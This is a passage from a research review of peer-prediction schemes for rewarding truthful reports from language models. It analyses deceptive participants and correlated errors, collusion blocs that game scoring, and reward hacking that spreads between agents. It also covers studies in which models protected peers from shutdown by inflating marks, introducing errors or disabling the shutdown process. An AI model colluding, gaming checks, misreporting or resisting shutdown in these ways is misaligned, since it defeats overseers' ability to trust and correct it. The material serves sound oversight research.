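For single answers, a stronger expert eventually lowered the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct. The table gives this correlation for participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

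| Parameters of the expert or judge | 0.135B | 0.36B | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Direct marks from a judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that even useful scores correlate weakly with a yes-or-no outcome, but that doesn't explain a negative correlation. They recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best expert. That is sensible where such questions exist, but an expert that works on checkable questions may fail on the uncheckable ones the method is meant for.

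### When deceivers are half the group

The scores also depend on how many participants are honest. Suppose four agents judge claims in the standard example, some of them invert their signals, and the expert treats every report as honest.

| Deceivers among four agents | Honest agent's average score | Deceiver's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | −0.21 |
| 2 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| 3 | −0.21 | −0.02 |

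Such an expert favours whichever side is larger. An expert that used earlier answers to identify which agents disagree could correct for this, but it would then reward inverted reports as much as honest ones.

Qiu and colleagues ran the corresponding test with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and instructed one, two or three of them to deceive. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a lone deceiver scored below the honest copies, but deceivers scored above them once they made up half the group. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M as the expert, honest copies still scored higher when the group was evenly split, and the results were mixed when three of the four deceived. With this smaller expert, switching one participant to deception while keeping the others' answers fixed lowered that participant's score overall in all three groups.

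This tests a deceptive majority, but not agents that optimise their reports together. Each deceiver followed a prompt to write a false but convincing answer. The deceivers had not trained on the score and did not coordinate on a particular falsehood. Agents trained together could settle on the same false answer, or on some pattern in the wording that the expert learns to use but cannot anticipate. In the standard example, two agents whose reports always match, by a rule the expert can't work out, would each earn ln 2 = 0.69, ten times the honest average. Both theorems concern one agent deviating alone. In their talk, Qiu and colleagues proposed a large and diverse group as a defence against collusion, but called this a heuristic rather than a robust solution.

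### Peer elicitation games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also applies multi-task peer prediction to language models. One model answers questions, and three others, the discriminators, label each answer correct or incorrect. All four have about 7 billion parameters. Each discriminator receives Kong's determinant payment for batches of eight questions, summed over its peers. After each of ten rounds, every discriminator shifts probability towards the labels that would have raised its payment. The majority label then serves as the reward for the model that answers. The method adjusts only the output probabilities, not the models' parameters, so it needs little computation.

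The table compares the result with majority votes that use other ways of ranking answers, and with the best single discriminator. The tests cover school science (ARC), a wide range of academic subjects (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

| Accuracy | Best other voting method | Best single discriminator | Peer elicitation, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
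| ARC-Challenge | 78.0% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 18.1% | 17.4% | 22.5% |

The weaker discriminators gained most, with one rising from 42% to 69% on MMLU. Much of the improvement over other voting methods therefore came from weak models moving closer to the strongest, though the final vote beat the strongest model on every test. The GPQA result is still below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

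Chen and colleagues prove that the discriminators' strategies converge to a truthful equilibrium, but only if they start near one. The proof restricts every strategy to a small neighbourhood of a truthful reference and assumes that the payment has a single smooth peak there. The theorem states that the equilibrium is unique, but this can be true only within that neighbourhood. If all the discriminators always say "correct", each earns zero whatever it reports, so that is an equilibrium too. The proof therefore shows that discriminators return to truthful reporting after small departures from it, but not what happens to models that start further away.

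Chen and colleagues also assume that the discriminators' judgements are independent once the truth is fixed, and argue that this follows from running the models separately. Separate runs prevent copying, but models with common training may still make the same errors. One discriminator was the same model that wrote the answers, and another was a DeepSeek model built on a Qwen base.

### Scoring written reviews

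The same idea can reward people for written reviews, which are too varied for the multi-task methods. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scores a review by how probable a language model rates another reviewer's text when given that review. A second version also gives the model a synopsis, such as a paper's abstract. A review that only restates the abstract then earns nothing extra, since the model could have made the same prediction without the review. A language model rewrites the reviews in a standard style before they are scored, because two reviewers who merely write alike would otherwise seem to share information.

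On reviews from a machine-learning conference, both versions scored human reviews highest on average, followed by GPT-4 reviews and then GPT-3.5 reviews. The version with the synopsis penalised machine-written reviews more. Lu and colleagues prove that honest effort is an approximate equilibrium if the language model's predictions are close enough to the true probabilities. The synopsis removes one easy source of agreement, but reviewers can also agree because they share a misconception that isn't in the synopsis.

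### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues note that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion with a measure that also uses the probabilities models give to each option.

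Some of this coincidence comes from the questions. If one wrong option is especially tempting, people who have never met will choose it too, so agreeing more often than random picking would predict is weak evidence of a link between the models. The cause hardly matters for a relative reward, though, because matching wrong answers earn the same reward whatever made them match.

The pattern also appears in specialised fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote did not always select that answer.

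Mixing models from different developers can do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read models' judgements from their internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Shared errors depend on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation. For example, if two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering the error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

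Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They asked models to judge pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both statements, they must share an error, because one of the statements is false. In the models' text outputs, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check alone could show that at least 11% were. The check misses every case in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

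### How many independent agents a group is worth

A standard formula from survey statistics turns a correlation into an effective number of agents. If n agents' errors have the same variance v and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average error is (v/n)[1 + (n − 1)r]. The average of m independent agents has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

Ten agents with an error correlation r of 0.6 are equivalent to 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent agents. Adding more agents of the same kind can never raise this number above 1/r, or about 1.67.

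*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* uses this formula to get its figure of 2.18 effective votes. The average correlation was 0.391, which limits the panel to about 2.6 effective votes however many judges are added. The first five judges already supplied 1.96. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

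The formula gives the variance of an average, but the chance that the whole group is wrong together depends on how the errors coincide. Suppose that in the standard example all ten agents receive one common signal for 60% of claims and separate signals for the rest, which gives a correlation of 0.6. A majority vote is then right 87% of the time, compared with 98% for ten independent agents. If all ten say "true", the chance that the claim is true is 81%, barely more than the 80% from a single report.

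### How shared errors distort the reward

Shared errors don't necessarily give an agent a reason to lie. When two honest agents in the standard example have errors with a correlation of 0.6, they match on 87% of claims, and honest reporting is still each one's best strategy under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Each earns 0.37, compared with 0.18 when their errors are independent.

The rule can then give a more accurate agent a lower reward. Suppose nine agents are right 80% of the time with this correlation, and a tenth is right 90% of the time with independent errors. The tenth matches each of the others on 74% of claims and earns 0.24, while the nine earn 0.36 on average.

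For people with fixed opinions, this is mainly unfair. It is more serious for a model in training, because training can change what the model believes as well as what it reports. A model rewarded in this way would learn the group's mistakes along with the group's knowledge. Kim and colleagues found a similar bias when one model, the judge, supplied the answer key for marking other models. The marks overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because errors that matched the judge's counted as correct, and understated the accuracy of stronger models.

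### Deducting what a language model already explains

One remedy is to identify agreement that comes from a known shared source and pay only for the rest. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for crowd work, where some workers hand their tasks to a language model, so their labels agree with little effort. The payer also has a language model label the questions, then groups them by those labels. Within each group, the scheme pays for agreement on the same question minus agreement across different questions, as correlated agreement does.

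Suppose the reference model in the standard example is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the workers'. Among the claims it labels "true", two honest workers match 68% of the time on the same claim and 56% across claims, so each earns 0.115 instead of the usual 0.18. Cheaters who copy the reference's labels always match, both on the same claim and across claims, so they earn nothing.

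Cheaters are more likely to have a fresh answer from the same model, which may differ from the reference. If each fresh answer independently agrees with the model's usual one 90% of the time, two cheaters match on 82% of claims overall. The reference then explains only part of their agreement, and they earn 0.115, the same as honest workers.

Zhang and colleagues tested real data on offensive comments and on preferences between chatbot answers, and found that the reference labels did not fully explain the agreement between separate answers from one model. The scheme therefore has no guarantee against workers who form their own opinion and then blend it with a model's, for instance by answering "yes" if either opinion is "yes". It does discourage copying a model or guessing, as long as people's answers have more in common with each other than the cheaters' answers do, after accounting for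 the reference. This condition held when the reference labels came from the same model the cheaters used, but often failed when the models differed.

In simulations, Zhang and colleagues replaced up to 20% of the workers with cheaters who used GPT-4, and added others who guessed or mostly gave the most common label. On the preference data, an honest worker outscored a cheater 85% of the time under their method, compared with 70% under ordinary correlated agreement. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, the figures were 77% and 43%. On the three sets of labels for offensive comments, the improvement was one or two percentage points. Older statistical methods often did better than theirs when no cheaters used a language model, or when each used a different one.

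### When the reference knows the answer

This method treats human judgement as the standard and agreement with a language model as suspect. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method could reward the wrong agreement if models become much better than people. When all the agents are language models, the method can't separate good agreement from suspect agreement in this way, because the reference may share the agents' knowledge as well as their mistakes.

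In the extreme case, the reference is always right, so the claims in the standard example are grouped by their correct answers. Within each group, two honest agents with independent errors match no more often on the same claim than on different ones, so they earn nothing. Agents with an error correlation of 0.6 earn 0.19, because the scheme has removed the agreement that comes from knowing the answer and rewards only shared mistakes. A useful reference would have to share the agents' errors but not their knowledge, which is hard to check without an answer key.

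Qiu and colleagues' score includes a similar deduction, because its baseline removes whatever the expert can predict alone. The next table assumes that two agents are each right 80% of the time, that their errors have a correlation of 0.6, and that the expert has these figures.

| What the expert knows about the claim | Average score for a right answer | Average score for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
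| Nothing | +0.40 | −0.06 |
| The correct answer | +0.06 | +0.54 |

An expert model that can answer correctly already assigns a high probability to the target giving the correct answer, so a right answer from the source barely improves its prediction. A wrong answer improves it more, because it indicates that the target has probably made the same mistake. This could explain why the 7-billion-parameter expert tended to score wrong answers higher when most of the participants were smaller, and why Mistral-7B favoured deceivers in an evenly split group, where the simple model above predicts a tie. Qiu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

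An ignorant expert does better only if the agents' errors differ somewhat. If their errors are identical, the source's answer always reveals the target's, and right and wrong answers both earn 0.69.

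## Collusion: agents that coordinate their reports

Agents that make the same errors can earn higher rewards without intending to. Agents can also raise their rewards by coordinating their reports on something other than their signals, such as whether each claim has an even number of letters. In a larger group, whether this raises an agent's reward depends on how many of its peers do the same.

### How large a bloc has to be

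In the standard example, under Dasgupta and Ghosh's multi-task rule, a bloc member that reports the feature earns 0.5 when its scoring peer is another member and 0 when the peer is honest. If a share q of its scoring peers belong to the bloc, it earns 0.5q on average. Once q passes 36%, this is more than the 0.18 an agent earns when everyone is honest.

Smaller blocs can still be stable, because they also lower the reward for honesty. An honest agent earns 0.18 against each honest peer and nothing against a bloc member, so it averages 0.18(1 − q) when a fraction q of its peers belong to the bloc. Reporting the feature therefore earns more than honest reporting once q passes about 26%.

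Suppose the centre scores each of ten agents against the other nine. Once three of its peers report the feature, an agent earns 0.17 by joining them and 0.12 by staying honest. If it joins, each remaining honest agent has four such peers and a stronger reason to follow. When the bloc has five members, each member earns 0.22 and each honest agent earns 0.08.

Other payment rules have different thresholds. Kong's determinant rule pays almost eight times as much for reporting the feature as for honesty, so bloc members earn more than they would under universal honesty even if the bloc makes up only 13% of their peers. If the centre could pay for Shannon information directly, 10% would be enough. More accurate signals raise the threshold. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the bloc must make up 81% of a member's peers when signals are right 95% of the time.

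A small bloc can reach these shares if its members influence who scores whom. Li and colleagues studied the same problem in peer review. If a paper gets R random reviewers from a pool of A people, and its author has m allies in the pool, the expected number of allied reviewers is E = Rm/(A − 1), and the chance of getting at least one can't exceed E. In simulated conferences with 10,000 reviewers and four per paper, a ring of 20 got an allied reviewer on 0.8% of its papers. When reviewers could bid for papers and the organisers granted 10% of allies' bids, the figure rose to 87%, and enlarging the pool could not bring it below 86%. A peer-prediction bloc depends even more on controlling the assignments, because it has to supply a large share of its members' scoring peers, whereas a single friendly review can get a borderline paper accepted.

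### Coordinating without communicating

Agents can come to share a reporting rule by agreeing on it in messages, by each choosing whatever seems most obvious, or by repeating what has been rewarded before. Blocking messages prevents only explicit agreements.

Economists call an obvious choice a focal point, a term from Thomas Schelling. If two people must each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if they match, random choices succeed 1% of the time, but people often settle on 1, 50 or 100. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The instructions were to pick any answer, to guess what someone else would pick, or to try to coordinate. If mⱼ of n respondents choose answer j, the chance that two random respondents match is

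Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

For ten respondents who split seven to three, this is 48/90, or 53%.

The main comparison used seven open-weight models. When the instruction was simply to pick, the models matched each other more often than people did, so much of their agreement required no attempt to coordinate. Their lead over people shrank when the instruction was to guess or coordinate, and people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions, where cultural associations mattered more. Models from the same family matched substantially more often than mixed groups.

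Additional reasoning did not help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote a long rationale and then chose the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. Agents with this habit would score well under multi-task scoring if they all saw "true" and "false" in the same order and that order varied randomly between claims, because the first option would then be a shared feature like the letter count. Shuffling the options separately for each agent would remove this feature but leave others in the text. However, Aharon and colleagues tested agreement on single answers, and a group may find it harder to agree on one rule for many claims.

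### What private messages add

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a private channel leads agents to favour each other. Teams of language models worked towards a common goal, such as allocating software tasks or scheduling meetings, and two members could also exchange messages that the others did not see. The study measured each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing its own action while the others kept theirs. The pair has an advantage if its average regret is lower than the rest of the team's.

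Adding the channel increased the pair's advantage in 11 of 19 models. If the channel made no difference, 11 or more models would still show an increase about a third of the time, so this count alone is weak evidence. When the pair was instructed to maximise its joint reward, the advantage increased in 15 models. A count that high would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

A judge model found clearly more signs of collusion in the messages of 15 models with that instruction, but in those of only two models without it. In one message from a pair without the instruction, an agent claims a task and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work, which looks like ordinary teamwork. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel.

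They also found "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to collude but often did not carry out the plan. In a simulated hospital, pairs often failed because neither member controlled the shared resources. A peer-prediction bloc doesn't face that obstacle, since each member needs to control only its own report.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) also found that messages increased coordination. Five sellers valued each lot of metal at $80, five buyers valued it at $100, and the competitive price was $90. Each session lasted 30 rounds. When sellers could message each other, their reasoning showed more coordination and their asking prices grew more alike. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, although the confidence intervals overlap.

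Pressure had a larger effect. Some sellers received a message, supposedly from their chief executive, threatening to decommission them if they did not keep profit margins healthy. Their average price rose to $96.26. Without this pressure, warning sellers that an overseer was reading their messages lowered the average price to $86.24, but sellers who received both the warning and the threat charged an average of $96.16.

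Charging more did not clearly increase the sellers' profits. Total profit averaged $378 under pressure and $451 without it, though both estimates are imprecise. Profit was lower under pressure because sellers who held out for high prices made fewer trades. Buyers can refuse an inflated price, but a scoring formula automatically rewards a bloc of agents that coordinate their reports.

### What carries over from price collusion

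In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), models repeatedly set prices without knowing the demand formula. Most were instructed to value future profits. The table gives averages over ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% | 195 |
| A patient model and one seeking immediate profit | 10% | 141 |
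| Two patient models, one unable to see its rival's past prices | 7% | 151 |
| Two patient models of different sizes | 21% | 458 |
| A patient model and a fixed Q-learning agent | 2% | Never |
| A patient model and a Q-learning agent that kept learning | 8% | Never |
| Three patient models | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient models | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient models | 3% | Never |

Q-learning is an older method that learns the value of each action by trial and error. The Q-learning agents changed prices often and did not respond when the language model tried to keep prices high. Models of different sizes still colluded. The larger one set a price level, and the smaller one learned to follow it.

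Price collusion is fragile because a seller can profit by undercutting a rival whose price is high. The seller is deterred only if the rival would notice the lower price, the seller expects it to retaliate, and the seller cares about the profits it would lose later, so short horizons and missing data weaken the collusion. Agents that collude by reporting a shared feature need no such deterrent, because an agent that returns to honest reporting while all its peers stay in the bloc immediately loses its reward. Hiding past reports may stop a bloc from forming, but it gives members of an established bloc no reason to leave.

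In peer scoring, the share of peers in the bloc matters more than the number of agents, whereas in a market each additional seller may undercut the rest. If half of a member's scoring peers belong to the bloc, the member earns 0.25 on average whether there are ten agents or a thousand. A larger group may still find it harder to settle on a common rule.

### Mutual approval that outlasts its reward

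*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studies what keeps collusion going after it has formed, using a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang designed earlier that year. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each check a different piece of code for bugs and then judge each other's work. An agent may accept the other's work only if it has received the complete log of the other's tool calls. These logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but each agent can send only two messages of 200 characters, so the rules require both agents to reject.

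However, accepting the other agent's work usually earns more, because the work is usually correct. Each agent earns 10 points if it judges the other's work correctly and another 10 if the other judges its work correctly. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted, and considered collusion to have formed once this had happened twice.

Cahyono saved 15 such histories for each of three models. The main experiments resumed each history with one change at a time, and the whole study had 1,325 runs. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

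| Change after collusion formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| New agent replaces one colluder, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
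| New agent replaces one colluder, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| New agents replace both colluders, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both agents lose their memory, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start the collusion but not to continue it. The penalty alone had no statistically significant effect. Adding a message that named the violation reduced collusion in all 15 of GPT-6-Luna's histories, but in only six of DeepSeek's and three of Gemini's.

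Replacing one agent after the reward stopped ended the pair's collusion, but the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. The new agent never did. When the reward continued, GPT-6-Luna pairs with one experienced colluder colluded within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 for pairs of new agents. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always colluded, with or without an experienced colluder. Collusion also re-formed in 69 of 90 runs in which the replacement was a different model.

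Erasing the agents' whole memory stopped collusion every time, but erasing part of it often did not. Erasing the past messages between the agents reduced collusion to 0% for GPT-6-Luna and 45% for Gemini but left it at 100% for DeepSeek. Erasing their private reflections left it at 66% or more for all three. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that could remember only their last five episodes stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory.

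Nine of the 45 histories began with an explicit agreement. In the other 36, one agent had relaxed the rule on its own. Both kinds of collusion usually continued after a notice that the reward had stopped. For Gemini, deleting past messages left collusion at 96% in the histories with an explicit agreement but cut it to 22% in the others, perhaps because the agents had also recorded the agreement in other parts of their memory.

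The most reliable remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. After telling the agents that they could now send complete logs, Cahyono planted faults in Bob's work. Alice accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

The game rewarded correct verdicts, so the experiment tests mutual approval that breaks a rule, not collusion under a peer-prediction score. The agents gained nothing from inaccuracy, and neither needed the other's acceptance to earn points for its own verdict. They also showed little loyalty. In further tests, GPT-6-Luna colluders had 60 chances to lie to an auditor to protect their partner and never did. When the partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for a favour, they accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases. Each agent seems to have learned that a summary was good enough evidence, and to have carried that habit to the next partner.

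A habit of reporting a shared feature would carry over less well to new peers. An agent that kept reporting the feature would earn nothing when paired with an honest newcomer, so a continuing reward would discourage the habit unless enough of the agent's other peers still shared it.

Cahyono's percentages may overstate how often collusion persists, because the histories came only from pairs that colluded within ten rewarded episodes. In a small pilot on database searches, telling GPT-6-Luna that the reward had stopped nearly ended the collusion, which occurred in 1 of 25 later episodes. Two market pilots failed because new agents did not start from competitive prices. One of them repeated Agrawal and colleagues' auction under profit pressure, and only one of its five sessions was trading above $92 when Cahyono changed the conditions.

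### Inflated marks for peers

When agents mark each other's work directly, they can collude simply by giving an ally a higher mark. In Li and colleagues' simulated conferences, members of a collusion ring could give each other's papers the top score. Depending on the conditions, DeepSeek agents did so in 88% to 100% of cases, and Qwen agents in 83% to 100%.

Models may also protect a peer without belonging to a ring. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* describes a test in which a model marks another agent's work, and company policy is to shut down any agent that scores below a threshold, such as 80. The other agent's true performance is below the threshold, so an honest mark would lead to its shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models it evaluated misbehaved to protect themselves or another model. Their methods included deliberately introducing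 errors into their responses and disabling the shutdown process.

A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, notes that some models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, refused the task because they considered shutting down the peer unethical. An open refusal interferes with marking, but it can't be mistaken for an honest assessment the way an inflated mark can. The threat of shutdown also gives these models a reason to be lenient that ordinary marking doesn't. Margalit and colleagues found that even without such a threat, marks changed when the marker could see whose answer it was marking.

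Peer prediction makes it harder for agents to do each other favours, because the payment depends on how their reports relate to each other. An agent cannot award points to a friend directly. To help, it must anticipate the friend's report or follow the same reporting rule.

### How a cheat spreads through a group

A group can come to share a rule without discussing it or planning to benefit together. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent wrote code for a problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade code written specially to pass the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified.

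Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. The label was part of the cause, because the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68% when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

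Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat serves as both permission and a worked example. A separate test supports the permission explanation. When single agents read that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing an example, compared with 4 of 68 that had not read this.

The behaviour also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared, which agrees with Cahyono's finding that memory sustains the behaviour.

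Vaid planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours and no code was labelled as accepted. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the final level at 12%. In a separate experiment with small teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

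Most of these experiments used one model, GPT-5.6-Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found the opposite ordering in 2026, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5.

Vaid's agents gained nothing when a teammate cheated, but in peer scoring each agent that adopts the bloc's rule raises the reward of every other member. If agents can see which reports earned the most, they can learn the rule and that following it earns more. Enough agents may then join that each remaining honest agent would do better to join too. In the example above, this takes only three of an agent's nine peers.

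### Is collusion among AI systems fragile?

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that developers can prevent collusion even among systems far more capable than people. According to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts the argument, collusion is easier when the actors are few and similar, communicate freely, and decide repeatedly while observing each other's actions. It is also easier when it can succeed without everyone taking part, and when all the actors know that these conditions hold. Developers can create the opposite conditions by using many different systems, assigning some to find faults in the others' work, and restricting what the systems can communicate or remember. Many of these choices also improve the answers, which gives developers another reason to make them.

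The usual reply is that sufficiently capable systems will find a way to cooperate if all of them would benefit. They might not need to communicate, because each could predict how the others reason and then cooperate with those likely to reciprocate. Only exactly opposed goals would remove every possible gain from cooperation, and current training methods can't reliably produce such goals. Copies of one system should find cooperation especially easy, because they reason alike.

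The evidence for Drexler's position is strongest on memory. Wiping the agents' memory ended collusion in all of Cahyono's histories, so systems that start each task afresh should be safer. But Cahyono's agents had fixed parameters and learned only from the text in their context. A model trained on a relative reward stores what it learns in its parameters, so wiping the conversation does not remove it.

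Diversity among agents helps less consistently. Pairing language models with Q-learning agents prevented stable price collusion, but language models of different sizes colluded almost as strongly as identical ones. Collusion also returned in most of Cahyono's pairings of different models. In Agrawal and colleagues' auctions, a mixture of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers had an average price of $89.37, between $91.44 for GPT-4.1 alone and $88.63 for Claude alone. Using models from different companies does not guarantee that they won't collude.

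Peer scoring lacks another of Drexler's safeguards, that one defector should be enough to defeat collusion. An auditor that finds a flaw can show it to whoever makes the decision, but a peer-prediction centre can only compare reports. If half the agents remain honest, the bloc still outscores them and earns more than it would if everyone were honest. Deposits that agents forfeit if an audit catches them could give defectors more influence, but only if the centre can check some of the answers.

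None of these experiments can refute the argument about highly capable systems, since the models tested were far less capable. In Aharon and colleagues' tests, additional reasoning did not improve coordination, which is slight evidence against the idea that better reasoners coordinate more easily. But samples from a single model in training don't need to reason about each other to coordinate. Every update changes them all together, so all of an agent's scoring peers can join the bloc at once, a share far above the 36% threshold.

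## Sybils and clones: one operator behind many identities

A bloc of separate agents has to agree on a common rule, and each member has to follow it. An operator who runs every member under a different name avoids both problems. The operator may not even need to misreport, because under many relative rewards, ten copies of an honest agent receive more in total than one.

### Why a network can't count its members

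In *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper on peer-to-peer networks, Douceur distinguished entities from the identities they present to others. Such networks often guard against faulty machines by giving the same job to several of them, which doesn't help if one machine answers under several names. Without a trusted authority, a member can check that two identities belong to different entities either by testing them itself or by relying on other identities to vouch for them.

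A test requires each identity to do something that one entity could not do several times at once, such as solve a computational puzzle within a time limit. The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so an entity with a hundred times as much computing power as that member can pass as a hundred members. All identities must also take the test at the same time, or one machine can take it repeatedly under new names.

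Letting members vouch for new identities creates further weaknesses. If ten endorsements are enough to admit an identity, ten dishonest members can admit as many false identities as they like. Even one weak attacker can succeed if honest members run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest members, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of ten and collect enough endorsements for 100 identities. Douceur concluded that a large network can't rule out the attack without a central authority. That authority may be implicit, as when a network identifies machines by their internet addresses and so relies on whoever allocates them.

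Copying is easier for software agents than for people. A person with ten accounts on a review site still has to write ten reviews, whereas the operator of an AI agent can compute one answer and submit it ten times. Opening accounts is easy too. *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, a 2024 invitation to enter forecasting bots in a tournament, pointed out that adding a plus sign to an existing Google address is enough to open another account. Requiring computational puzzles would not do much to prevent duplicate accounts, since an AI company may have thousands of times as much computing power as a hobbyist.

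Sybils and clones overlap but are not the same. Two companies that deploy the same open-weight model are running clones, but neither is running sybils. An operator who enters ten different models under ten names is running sybils that are not clones, and their signals may be largely independent. When a developer samples 64 answers from one model during training, the common source is known, so the developer can adjust the scoring for it. A centre facing hidden sybils has to detect them or use a payment rule under which an operator doesn't profit from extra identities.

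### Extra identities under a competitive score

Kilgour and Gerchak's competitive rule pays each forecaster its own score minus the average score of the others. Suppose that m honest rivals each score s, and that one operator enters k identical forecasts, each scoring s + d. Each of the operator's identities then receives

(s + d) − [(k − 1)(s + d) + ms] / (k + m − 1) = md / (k + m − 1),

and the operator's total is

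kmd / (k + m − 1).

Each new identity collects another payment. It also raises the average that the centre subtracts from the operator's other identities, but not by enough to cancel the gain. The table is for nine rivals and an advantage of d = 0.1. Its last column shows the total for honest copies in the standard example when the centre uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's multi-task rule and scores every identity against all the others.

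| Identities | Operator's total, competitive score | Each rival's payment, competitive score | Operator's total, multi-task peer prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.011 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.18 | −0.020 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.35 | −0.038 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.056 | 3.40 |

Under the competitive score, the operator's whole gain comes from its rivals' losses and approaches 0.9 as the number of identities grows. The operator still does best to report honestly under every name, because its total rises with its own scores and it can't affect the rivals' scores. Extra identities also multiply losses, so they help only an operator who expects to beat the average.

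Contests that divide a fixed prize don't have even that limit. Witkowski and colleagues' lottery gives each of n entrants a 1/n chance of winning, adjusted for accuracy. An operator with ten identities against nine equally accurate rivals therefore wins 53% of the time, compared with 10% with one identity.

### Honest copies in peer prediction

Under the multi-task rule, an honest agent in the standard example earns 0.18 on average against an independent peer. Two copies that share one signal each earn 0.5 against the other, without lying or coordinating, because they always match on the same claim and match half the time across different claims (1 − 0.5 = 0.5).

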